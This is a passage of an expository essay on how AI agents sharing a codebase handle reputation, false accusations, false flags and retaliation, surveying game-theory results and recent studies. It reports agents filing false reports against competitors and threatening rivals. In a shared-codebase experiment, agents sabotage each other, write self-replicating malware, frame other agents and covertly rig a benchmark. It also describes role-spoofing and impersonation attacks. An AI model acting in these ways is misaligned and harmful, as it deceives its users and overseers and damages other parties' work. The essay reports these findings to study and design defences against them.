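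The three lowest results with gossip varied a lot between runs. The models that Zhu and colleagues classify as reasoning models mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, even with gossip, which suggests they were responding to the incentive. They also usually criticized defectors, while the chat models more often commented on defections neutrally.

Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation if the agents had no agreed meaning for the signals. Even when the researchers defined the signals, several models cooperated less than with full messages. So a log that only marks agents as good or bad should at least include definitions of the marks, and adding a reason for each mark may help further.

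This experiment did include some wrong information. Agents sometimes praised defectors or criticized cooperators, and in separate tests two attackers spread false criticism. But the agent that reported an event had always seen correctly what happened and who did it, whereas a codebase agent relying on the log could be honestly mistaken. Every message also went to every agent, so the arrangement was more like a shared record than word of mouth, and disagreements had less chance to develop.

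To prove that gossip can work, Zhu and colleagues use a strategy in which agents help only those that have never defected. If agents following this strategy rely on reports, one honest mistake in a report would permanently exclude an innocent agent. The language models weren't required to be this strict, and it is unclear how readily they would forgive a reported defection.

### Reputation without much gossip

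*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* separates the effect of reputation from that of gossip. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a system called RepuNet in which each agent writes a short description of every agent it deals with and gives that agent a score from −1 to 1. Agents use these reputations to decide whom to deal with again and can pass on gossip. The researchers tested 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. The table shows cooperation rates over the last five rounds.

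| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In RepuNet, gossip added only two to four percentage points once agents kept reputations based on their own dealings. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' results, because their agents never met the same partner twice and knew nothing about each other without gossip, whereas RepuNet's agents could meet a partner again and remember how it had behaved. RepuNet also limited the effect of gossip by preventing an agent from connecting with a stranger it had heard about until the two had met. Ten agents that work together every day are more like RepuNet's agents, so they may need less gossip than agents on a large marketplace.

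About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive. Ren and colleagues cite research that found the opposite tendency in people. Agents that mostly pass on praise are less likely to spread false accusations, but also less likely to warn others about real defectors.

RepuNet's main experiments did not test what happens when agents have wrong information about who defected. Such a test would be easy to add to either system. Researchers could show one witness a false account of an interaction that blames an innocent agent, let the witness report it in good faith, and count how many other agents then refuse the innocent agent and for how long. To check for the punishment dilemma, they would also need to count how many agents get a bad reputation for refusing the innocent agent.

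## Guarding against false accusations and false flags

A witness that honestly passes on a wrong account harms an innocent agent as much as one that makes the account up, but the owner should treat them differently. The honest witness needs better evidence, while the dishonest one will keep accusing innocent agents as long as it gains by it. In the codebase, agent B might gain a lot from agent A's suspension if their companies compete for the same customers.

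B can frame A in two ways. It can falsely report to the owner that A deleted a module, or it can delete the module itself and leave evidence that points to A, which is a false flag. After a false report, the owner knows who made the accusation and can check how reliable that agent has been. A false flag may involve no accuser, and honest agents that see the forged evidence will report A in good faith.

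A single wrong report doesn't show that the reporter lied. At the error rates in the worked case, an agent that reports whichever agent is identified in the log will be wrong 47% of the time. The choice of target is more informative. If mistakes fell at random on the nine other agents, four wrong reports from one agent would all hit the same target only once in 729 times. If that target was also the reporter's closest competitor, the owner would have good reason to suspect the reporter. But the same pattern would appear if one agent's actions were repeatedly logged under another's name, so the owner should check whether other agents' reports show it too.

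### Agents that learned to lie about competitors

The main evidence on false reports comes from Ye and Steinhardt, who ran three simulated environments for 15 rounds each.

- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents each advertised a product, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite post. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, prohibited deceptive claims.
- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. The rules came from OpenAI's policies and prohibited harmful or inaccurate content.
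- In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake of 3,000 fish. Each could take up to 100 fish per round, and all could see each other's catches. The stock regrew, but the fishery closed for good if it fell below 100.

Half the agents in each run were misaligned because the researchers had fine-tuned them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. The other half had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. All the agents ran on Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model. Their prompts included the rules, a request to report violations, and a note that a report could get its target banned. In the first set of runs, any report permanently removed its target.

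The misaligned agents filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments, although nobody had trained or told them to. One wrote in its reasoning that it would report another agent because their products competed directly. Because of these false reports, the system removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as agents that broke the rules. A few misaligned agents also threatened competitors or asked others to help report a third agent.

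In the fishing environment, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. A marketing agent gains from removing any competitor, even one that follows the rules, because votes become available. A fishing agent gains most from removing whoever is overfishing, and that agent is usually guilty.

Other features of the fishing environment may have contributed. Catches were public, which made violations easy to spot. Violations were also more common than in some other environments. The study's automated judge found that about 55% of fishing agents broke a rule at some point, compared with 31% of marketing agents, so even a random accusation would have been right more often. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the figure for chatbot agents was 56% and their reports were often false.

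Self-interest soon stopped keeping reports accurate after the researchers replaced the fine-tuned misaligned agents with ones prompted to win at all costs. The prompt did not mention reporting, yet these agents filed so many false reports in the fishing environment that most agents were gone within three rounds.

The main results also held for GPT-OSS-120B, another open-weight model. Fine-tuning on 20,000 examples instead of 10,000 led to more false reports, while the number of competitors made no clear difference. Some of the reports counted as false were probably accurate, because the automated judge missed 20–24% of the agents that a more thorough judge flagged as violators.

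### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms.

- Naive removes every agent that anyone reports.
- Checked has a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, review the target's visible actions over the last three rounds. It removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. A failed report costs the reporter nothing.
- Backfire uses the same check but removes the reporter if the report fails.
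- RepVote gives every agent a reliability score. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and the check takes place only when the total reaches 2/3.
- EscRepVote works like RepVote, except that false reports carry more weight in the score than valid ones, and each false report carries more weight than the last.

Under RepVote, an agent that has filed v valid and f false reports has a reliability of

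(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3, just enough for its first report to trigger a check. The weakness of this formula is that an agent can offset its false reports with accurate ones, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. They first consider counting each false report k times:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + kf).

EscRepVote goes further. The first false report counts k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times, and so on, which gives

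(2 + v) / (3 + v + k·f(f + 1)/2).

The researchers set k to 3. The table shows the reliability of an agent with four valid reports and two false ones.

| Formula | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| RepVote | 6 / (3 + 4 + 2) | 0.67 |
| Each false report counts three times | 6 / (3 + 4 + 6) | 0.46 |
| EscRepVote | 6 / (3 + 4 + 3 + 6) | 0.375 |

Under RepVote, this agent is as credible as a newcomer even though a third of its reports were false. Under EscRepVote, one report from it no longer triggers a check. Reporting the same target in two rounds could still trigger one, since 2 × 0.375 is more than 2/3, but an innocent target would be safe unless the check gave the wrong result.

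The difference grows with the number of reports. An agent that files 300 reports can make 100 of them false under RepVote and keep its reliability at 2/3 or higher. That limit falls to 42 if each false report counts three times, and to only 9 under EscRepVote.

EscRepVote also penalizes honest agents for occasional mistakes. An agent's reliability eventually falls towards zero if any fixed share of its reports is false, however small. The reliability of an honest agent that is wrong 5% of the time drops below 2/3 after about 107 reports. If the agent relied on the log in the worked case, its reliability would drop below 2/3 almost immediately. This hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds, but old mistakes would need to expire in a codebase that operates for years.

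The agents in these experiments never saw their own scores or learned which reports had failed, so the scores could filter out false reports but not deter them. An owner who announced the scoring rule might get fewer false reports or more careful laundering.

### How well the mechanisms worked

The researchers tested each mechanism against four types of misaligned agent: the fine-tuned agents, agents prompted to win at all costs, agents given a hint that they could use reports to eliminate competitors, and agents told to use reports that way. The score compares how many violators a mechanism removed with how many innocent agents it removed. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

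| Environment | Misaligned agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| | Hinted to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
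| | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| | Hinted to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| | Hinted to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

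EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and missed second place in the other by 0.01. It also needed less checking than Checked in eight of them.

Backfire came first in five settings, all with agents whose prompts encouraged them to abuse reports. These agents file so many false reports that Backfire removes them quickly. Against the fine-tuned chatbot agents, though, Backfire scored 0.72, the worst result in the table. Honest agents sometimes file a mistaken report, and the small model sometimes rejects a correct one, and in both cases Backfire removes the reporter. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a failed report, so a dishonest agent stays until another agent's report against it passes the check.

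Small differences in the table mean little. When the researchers reran EscRepVote with k = 3 and half as many runs, its score against the fine-tuned marketing agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76. The lowest scores are probably a better guide for an owner who doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect. EscRepVote never scored below 1.77, while every other mechanism fell to 1.25 or less in at least one setting.

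Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad, and that an attacker could target the model that does the checking. The second risk seems serious because the model reads the reporter's explanation, which a dishonest agent could write to mislead it. Their analysis of laundering also covers only a single reporter with a fixed strategy, so it leaves out groups that coordinate their accusations.

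New identities undermine these scores, as they undermine exclusion, because a newcomer starts at 2/3. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, lists among its main threats an attacker who controls many identities that are each valid. In the codebase, the owner could prevent this by scoring the ten companies instead of their agents.

The experiments left no doubt about who had done what, which is the most important limit on applying them to the codebase. The checking model read the target's own posts, answers or catches and only had to decide whether they broke a rule. In the codebase, it could confirm that someone had deleted a module but be unable to tell whether it was A.

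### When nobody checks the accusation

Agents that hear an accusation may have no way to check it. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how 40 open-weight model configurations responded to 1,224 accusations in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the wolves hidden among them. The models took the role of villagers and rated other players from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf).

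A direct accusation raised suspicion of its target by an average of 0.98 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.74 if it was a wolf. In both cases, the models also became less suspicious of the accuser. Across all messages, including those that only voiced suspicion, models that already trusted the accuser raised their suspicion of the target by 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if it was a wolf. The models couldn't see who was a wolf, so this isn't necessarily a reasoning error. But it means a dishonest agent can benefit from earning trust before it makes a false accusation, much like an agent that launders its reputation under RepVote.

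Larger models were better at using their distrust of an accuser. When a wolf accused someone, models with at least 30 billion parameters that already distrusted the wolf became slightly less suspicious of the target and more suspicious of the wolf. The study did not include leading closed models, which may be harder to fool.

The accused agent may not defend itself well either. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, falsely accused agents often damaged correct work. They couldn't access the evidence that would have cleared them, and they should have left their work alone and asked for it. The researchers also recorded whether agents accepted responsibility for faults they had not caused. Since an agent may agree with a false accusation, an owner shouldn't treat a confession as proof unless it contains details that the accusation did not.

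### The 2018 Winter Olympics attack

False flags are harder to study than false reports because a successful one looks like an ordinary attack by someone else. The best-documented failed false flag is from February 9, 2018, when malware hit the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The malware disrupted thousands of computers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

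Some investigators noticed similarities between the Olympic malware and the work of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The strongest clue was in the part of the malware that wiped files. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record called a Rich header in the programs they build, listing the tools used. The header in the file-wiping part was identical to one from Lazarus.

The security company Kaspersky reported on its research site, Securelist, that the header did not match the rest of the program. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, but the code contained a start-up routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The attackers had copied the header from Lazarus. Kaspersky also found a version of the malware with a genuine header. If its timestamp is right, the attackers built that version less than two hours after the attack. They may have been in a hurry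 and forgotten to forge the header.

Official attribution took over two and a half years. In October 2020, the UK government announced in *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The government judged the unit at least 95% likely to be responsible. The United States charged six of the unit's officers that month.

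The false flag failed because the attackers forged one clue and left others that contradicted it. Someone investigating AI agents can look for similar contradictions, for instance by checking whether A's session was still running when the log recorded the deletion. A clue that seems conclusive deserves the same scrutiny. Baliga and colleagues give the example of a snippet of code that only North Korean attackers use. Once other attackers know that investigators rely on such a snippet, they have a reason to copy it.

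### Which agents attract false flags

Baliga and colleagues also extended their deterrence model so that one attacker can imitate any of the others, and the defender takes this into account. They prove that, other things being equal, this attacker imitates a more aggressive attacker at least as often as a less aggressive one. The same is true of attackers that are easier to identify, detect or copy.

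An imitator may benefit from choosing an agent that is easy to identify. If the log nearly always correctly attributes that agent's defections, an entry naming the agent is more likely to be genuine, so the owner has less reason to suspect an imitator.

In the worked case, suppose agent C defects in 1% of rounds, like the others, but can choose which agent the log lists as the defector whenever the log registers one of C's defections. The owner knows that C can do this. The table shows how likely each agent is to be guilty when the log lists the agent that C imitates.

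| Agent that C imitates | Imitated agent is guilty | C is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| One that defects in 1% of rounds | 32% | 40% |
| The same, but the log names it correctly only 40% of the time | 19% | 48% |
| One that defects in 10% of rounds | 83% | 10% |

C is clearly safest when it imitates the aggressive agent. The 2018 attack fits this pattern, since North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. Baliga and colleagues mention that Russian hackers also used Iranian tools to hide the origin of break-ins in the Middle East.

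A bad reputation can also help an agent, because it can plausibly claim that it was framed. When GhostNet, a spying operation run from computers in China, was discovered in 2009, investigators considered whether another state had set it up there to mislead them. Baliga and colleagues suggest that such doubts help explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate against China. The owner of the codebase would have the same reason to hesitate before punishing the agent with the worst record.

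Nobody seems to have tested the imitation result on AI agents. It also assumes an attacker that chooses its victim strategically, but an agent trying to remove a competitor would imitate that competitor whatever its reputation.

### What makes an AI agent easy to impersonate

An agent is easy to impersonate if others recognize it by something anyone can copy. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents often rely on role descriptions and conversational context to tell who they are dealing with, and their messages usually lack cryptographic authentication.

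*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent already knew its owner, it checked the account's ID and wasn't fooled. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and reassign administrator access. An agent that identified other agents by name would presumably be just as easy to fool.

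Checking writing style offers little protection against false flags. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) instructed five open-weight models to pose as GPT-4o. A classifier that used writing style to choose among six models was right only 29.6% of the time. A method based on how predictable the text was under each model was right 52.6% of the time.

One method for identifying the model behind an agent asks the agent to copy an awkward string of characters exactly into a tool call. Models divide text into units in different ways, so they tend to make different mistakes, and they also differ in how they try to correct them. The method reached 96% accuracy, and ten strings were enough for 92.8%.

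The method can expose a company that secretly runs a different model from the one it advertises, at least among the older models in the test. It is less useful after a false flag because it identifies only the model and needs a live agent to question, not just a log entry.

A competitor may be able to frame A without impersonating it, by making A do the damage. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reports attacks that make text in a tool's output look like a message from the user. In tests with agents, the attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on several models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. In the codebase, B could plant a comment in a file that leads A to delete a module. The log would then correctly show that A deleted the module, even though B had framed it.

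### What signed records would prove

A signed record makes tampering detectable, but it also has to contain the right information. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) says such a record should establish, for every important action, which agent took it, what the agent received and produced, and where the action came in the sequence. Neither the agent nor its operator should be able to deny or alter these details later without detection.

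Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that most monitoring tools collect their records from the agent or its operator, either of which could omit or invent entries. In Figuera's alternative, Sello, the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log that reveals any later tampering.

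The service that hosts the codebase could sign a receipt for each deletion and include the access token sent with the request. The table shows how much this would help A if B tried to frame it in different ways.

| What B does | What the receipt shows | Does it clear A? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the module and then accuses A, or forges A's name in a separate log | B's token | Yes |
| Deletes the module with A's stolen token | A's token | No |
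| Plants an instruction that A follows | A's token | Only if another record shows what A read |
| Deletes the module by a route that produces no receipts | No receipt | No |
| Persuades the host to sign a false receipt | A's token | No |

Signed records would therefore protect well against forged log entries but poorly against stolen tokens and planted instructions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that anchoring a record in a blockchain doesn't automatically prove who wrote it, whether the action was authorized, or whether the content is true.

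A missing receipt doesn't prove innocence either. Figuera distinguishes between showing that a receipt is genuine and showing that the set of receipts is complete, and the current version of Sello does only the first. Sello also encrypts receipts for owners to audit their own agents, so only B's owner could read the receipt for B's deletion, and B's owner would have little reason to share it. The codebase's owner would need the host to keep a readable copy.

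Services have little incentive to issue receipts, even though creating one takes only about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time. Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero. An owner who also hosts the code could start using receipts without waiting for anyone else.

Some rules can block an action before it happens, which leaves less to investigate. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that agents attach a mathematical proof that an action meets set conditions. If one condition barred agents from deleting another company's module, B could not get around it by using A's token or planting an instruction for A, unless the module belonged to A's company. This works only for rules that someone can state precisely.

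If a planted instruction succeeds, the investigator has to show that A would otherwise have behaved properly. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a "blame-shift certificate", which identifies where other agents departed from a standard declared in advance and shows, by replaying the events with those departures corrected, that the case against A no longer holds. The certificate also grades each framer's responsibility.

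Finding the relevant departures requires searching through combinations of them, which quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. For B's planted comment, the investigator would at least know where to start, and could rerun A's task with and without the comment. Because A's behaviour can vary between runs, they would have to run each version repeatedly and compare how often A deletes the module.

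## Preventing a mistaken punishment from escalating

Some innocent agents will be punished even if the owner checks accusations carefully. If a log entry wrongly attributes a deletion to agent A, and agent B responds by no longer checking its changes against A's code, A may stop checking its own changes against B's code. The two may then keep punishing each other long after the log entry has stopped mattering.

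### How one error starts a feud

An agent playing tit for tat helps in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. This deters defection because an agent loses a round of help each time it refuses to give help. But a tit-for-tat agent also punishes a refusal that was itself a punishment. The table shows two such agents in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, after B mistakenly refuses once.

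| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | helps | helps | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | helps | refuses by mistake | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | refuses | helps | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | helps | refuses | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | refuses | helps | 3 | −1 |

From round 2 on, the two agents take turns refusing to help, and each averages 1 unit per round instead of 2. Only another error can break the pattern, and it is as likely to leave both agents refusing as to leave both helping.

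To find the long-run result, suppose 1% of all moves come out as the opposite of what the agent intended. Let d be the share of rounds in which an agent refuses. Under tit for tat, an agent intends to refuse whenever the other has just refused, which is also a share d of the time. It actually refuses if it intended to help and made an error, or intended to refuse and didn't:

d = 0.01(1 − d) + 0.99d = 0.01 + 0.98d

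The solution is d = 0.5, so the agents cooperate only half the time. Cooperation falls gradually from 100% at the start to 75% in round 34 and 57% in round 100. A lower error rate slows the decline but leads to the same 50%.

That result depends on agents being equally likely to register a refusal that didn't happen and to overlook one that did. If an agent wrongly registers a refusal 1% of the time but overlooks a real one 10% of the time, refusals settle at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9% of rounds. Overlooking refusals limits retaliation, because an agent doesn't return a refusal it didn't notice. If agents never overlooked a refusal but sometimes wrongly registered one, cooperation would eventually disappear.

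### How much to forgive

An agent can also keep a mistaken punishment from escalating by deliberately ignoring some refusals. Under generous tit for tat, a rule Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1990, an agent always returns help, and after a refusal it still helps with probability g.

As with leniency toward agents with a bad reputation, g can't be too high. Refusing saves c in this round and costs b(1 − g) on average in the next, so it doesn't pay as long as

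g ≤ 1 − c/b = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

At g = 2/3, an agent intends to refuse after only a third of the other's refusals, so the earlier equation becomes

d = 0.01 + 0.98 × d/3.

Now d is 0.01/0.673, or about 1.5%, so the agents cooperate 98.5% of the time, close to the 99% they would reach if they forgave everything.

Too much forgiveness invites exploitation. The table compares different values of g. The last column ignores errors.

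| Chance of forgiving a refusal | How often two such agents cooperate | What an agent that always refuses earns from one of them, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 91.5% | 0.3 |
| 1/3 | 97.1% | 1 |
| 2/3 | 98.5% | 2 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 2.7 |

An agent that cooperates earns about 2 units per round, so always refusing earns more once g exceeds two-thirds. Errors make the response to a refusal less reliable, which lowers this limit to about 66%. If each round also has a one-in-eight chance of being the last, the limit drops to about 61%. An owner who doesn't know b and c precisely would do better to forgive a third of refusals. Compared with forgiving two-thirds, this gives up little cooperation and halves what a constant defector can take.

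The randomness of the forgiveness also matters. An agent could instead ignore every first refusal and retaliate only after two in a row, a rule known as tit for two tats. Isolated errors then do no lasting damage, but the agent never punishes an opponent that alternates between refusing and helping. That opponent earns an average of 2.5 units per round, while the lenient agent earns 0.5.

### How people handle errors

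People seem to become more lenient when they know errors happen. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's move. Players knew the error rate and learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. After each round, the game had a one-in-eight chance of ending. The table shows the results when helping gave the partner four times what the helper gave up.

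| | No errors | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Went back to cooperating after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share of players using tit for tat | 14% | 4% | 7% |

Errors at the lower rate did not measurably reduce cooperation, probably because players made allowances for them. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. Wherever the payoffs could support cooperation, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful strategies did not retaliate after a single defection.

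When help was worth only 1.5 times its cost, players cooperated 32% of the time, and always defecting was both the most common strategy and the most profitable. Leniency also attracted some exploitation: a few players said they had cooperated at first and then defected, hoping their partner would think the defection was an error.

FORRT's replication database entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one replication of the experiment, from 2016, which succeeded. Whether AI agents would be as lenient is unknown. The players had the error rate in their instructions, and an operator could easily put an error rate in an agent's prompt.

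### When neither side knows who started it

Most real feuds end eventually. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) proposes an explanation in which two groups, such as countries or ethnic groups, take turns acting. In each group, either all members are normal, meaning they prefer peace if the other side is peaceful, or all members always attack. Each side sees only a signal of the other's latest move. A peaceful move looks like an attack with probability π, but an attack never looks peaceful.

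A normal group that sees an attack usually attacks in turn, so one misperception starts a spiral. Neither side can see when the spiral began or who began it. But the longer it has been since cooperation last restarted, the more chances there have been for a mistake. If μ₀ is the prior probability that the other group is the aggressive type, then after t moves, a group that sees an attack puts that probability at

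μₜ = μ₀ / [μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)].

This falls as t grows. Eventually it is low enough for the group to risk a peaceful move, and if the other side is also normal, cooperation resumes.

For example, let μ₀ be 10% and π be 1%. Let mutual peace be worth 2, mutual attack 0, and being peaceful toward an attacker −1. A group will then risk peace once μₜ is below about 66%. After one move, an apparent attack is strong evidence, and μₜ is 92%. After six moves, μₜ is 65%, so the group tries peace.

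If misperceptions are ten times rarer, it takes 58 moves. Spirals start less often but last about ten times as long, so the share of moves spent in conflict falls only from 3.4% to 2.9%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the loss from conflict doesn't vanish even as misperceptions become extremely rare, provided the prior suspicion remains. Improving the log may therefore make the remaining errors harder to correct, because the agents trust it more.

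Better memory would help. A group that discovered it had started the conflict would realize that the other side's attacks were not evidence of that side's type, and would go back to cooperating at once. An AI agent that begins each session with an empty context is in much the same position as the groups in the model. Giving it the full, timestamped history of the dispute, instead of only the latest incident, could let it see who started the conflict.

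Nobody seems to have tested this model on AI agents, and it doesn't cover every dispute they might have, because it assumes that a normal group would rather respond to peace with peace than exploit it. In a donation game, where refusing always leaves a player better off in the short run, members of the model's groups would never cooperate, because each acts only once.

### Anthropic's shared-codebase experiment

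Teo's agents hardly retaliated in an anonymous public-goods game. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had more power over each other and behaved very differently. In each run, three instances of one Claude model worked on the same Python program from separate virtual machines. Each had instructions to rewrite the program in a different language, so at most one could succeed. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

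Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The agents did keep undoing each other's work, but only because each was following its own user's instructions. This type of attribution error is called a false alarm, because no agent had defected.

The agents then began protecting their own work and sabotaging the others'. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine and wrote increasingly aggressive malware, some of it self-replicating. Some also disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Because there were three agents, the victim could then retaliate against the wrong one.

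Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended.

- By force: one agent locked the others out.
- By passivity: all but one agent gave up.
- By truce: all the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on after four hours.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Anthropic says the older models escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

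The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic warns that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action faster. If the agents had been working on a live service, its users might have noticed the lockout well before the truce.

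Agents reached truces when they worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left each other messages in files and notes attached to code changes. Many apologized, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed among themselves to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the fastest version. The agent working in Rust privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and its reasoning included a warning not to be seen doing so. The other two agents accepted the result and gave up the codebase. This ended the conflict, but they had abandoned their users' instructions because of a contest that the Rust agent had helped to rig.

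A mistaken punishment should be easier to resolve than this, because the agents' goals are usually compatible once they clear up the mistake. But all three agents in each run were copies of one model, which may have helped them understand each other. Agents from different developers might take longer to reach a truce.

Training agents to be more forgiving can also make them easier to exploit. Anderson describes a trade-off between preventing exploitation and avoiding needless conflict. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business, Claude began lying, forming illegal cartels and threatening rivals in a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared after Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

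### Wargames with accidents

The closest test of how language models handle a misread move is a nuclear wargame. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival states in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of coming out one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen. The player learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the more severe action.

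Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total. The prompts invited the models to consider telling the other side about an accident, but none ever did. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Some players tried to take advantage of their own accidents. In one game, Gemini planned to use the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents twice escalated its already extreme choices to that level.

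Threats and punishment usually did not lead the opponent to de-escalate. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of the 285 explicit threats, and it de-escalated after four of the 28 uses of nuclear weapons. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but they never chose any.

GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. On a scale up to 1,000, the median of its highest action per game was 900 in those games and 175 in open-ended ones, though the two sets of games also used different scenarios.

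The refusal to concede may partly reflect the rules, which gave territory to the side that escalated further. A codebase doesn't normally reward escalation. The silence about accidents seems more likely to carry over, because an agent that causes damage by accident may gain nothing by admitting it, and other agents have no particular reason to believe the admission.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested a simpler conflict with no accidents. In each period, agents running on one of four models chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful opponent, but mutual peace was better than mutual attack. Each version ran 80 times.

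| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% |
| Two agents that could exchange messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents that knew the game had ten periods | 100% |

The prospect of being able to talk probably mattered more than anything the agents said, because almost all the attacks in the first two versions came in the first period, before either agent could have read a message. Since the first attack ended the game, these results concern pre-emptive attacks, not retaliation.

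Models may respond differently to the same provocation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise states in 151 scenarios, varying the states and wording. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. The researchers gave each model every prompt five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for just 43% of the escalation prompts. An owner who sees an agent respond calmly to one mistaken penalty can't assume it will do so next time.

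Offers of peace don't guarantee an agreement. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a war game in which they could see only part of the map. They sent many diplomatic messages, and ceasefires were among the options, but they almost never concluded a deal, perhaps because a player wins by destroying the other's base. About 58% of the illegal moves came from mistaken beliefs about the state of the game, so agents can misread a situation even when no one deceives them.

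### Ways to limit retaliation

Even when the evidence against an agent meets the owner's threshold of certainty, the owner can choose a response that does less damage if it turns out to be wrong.

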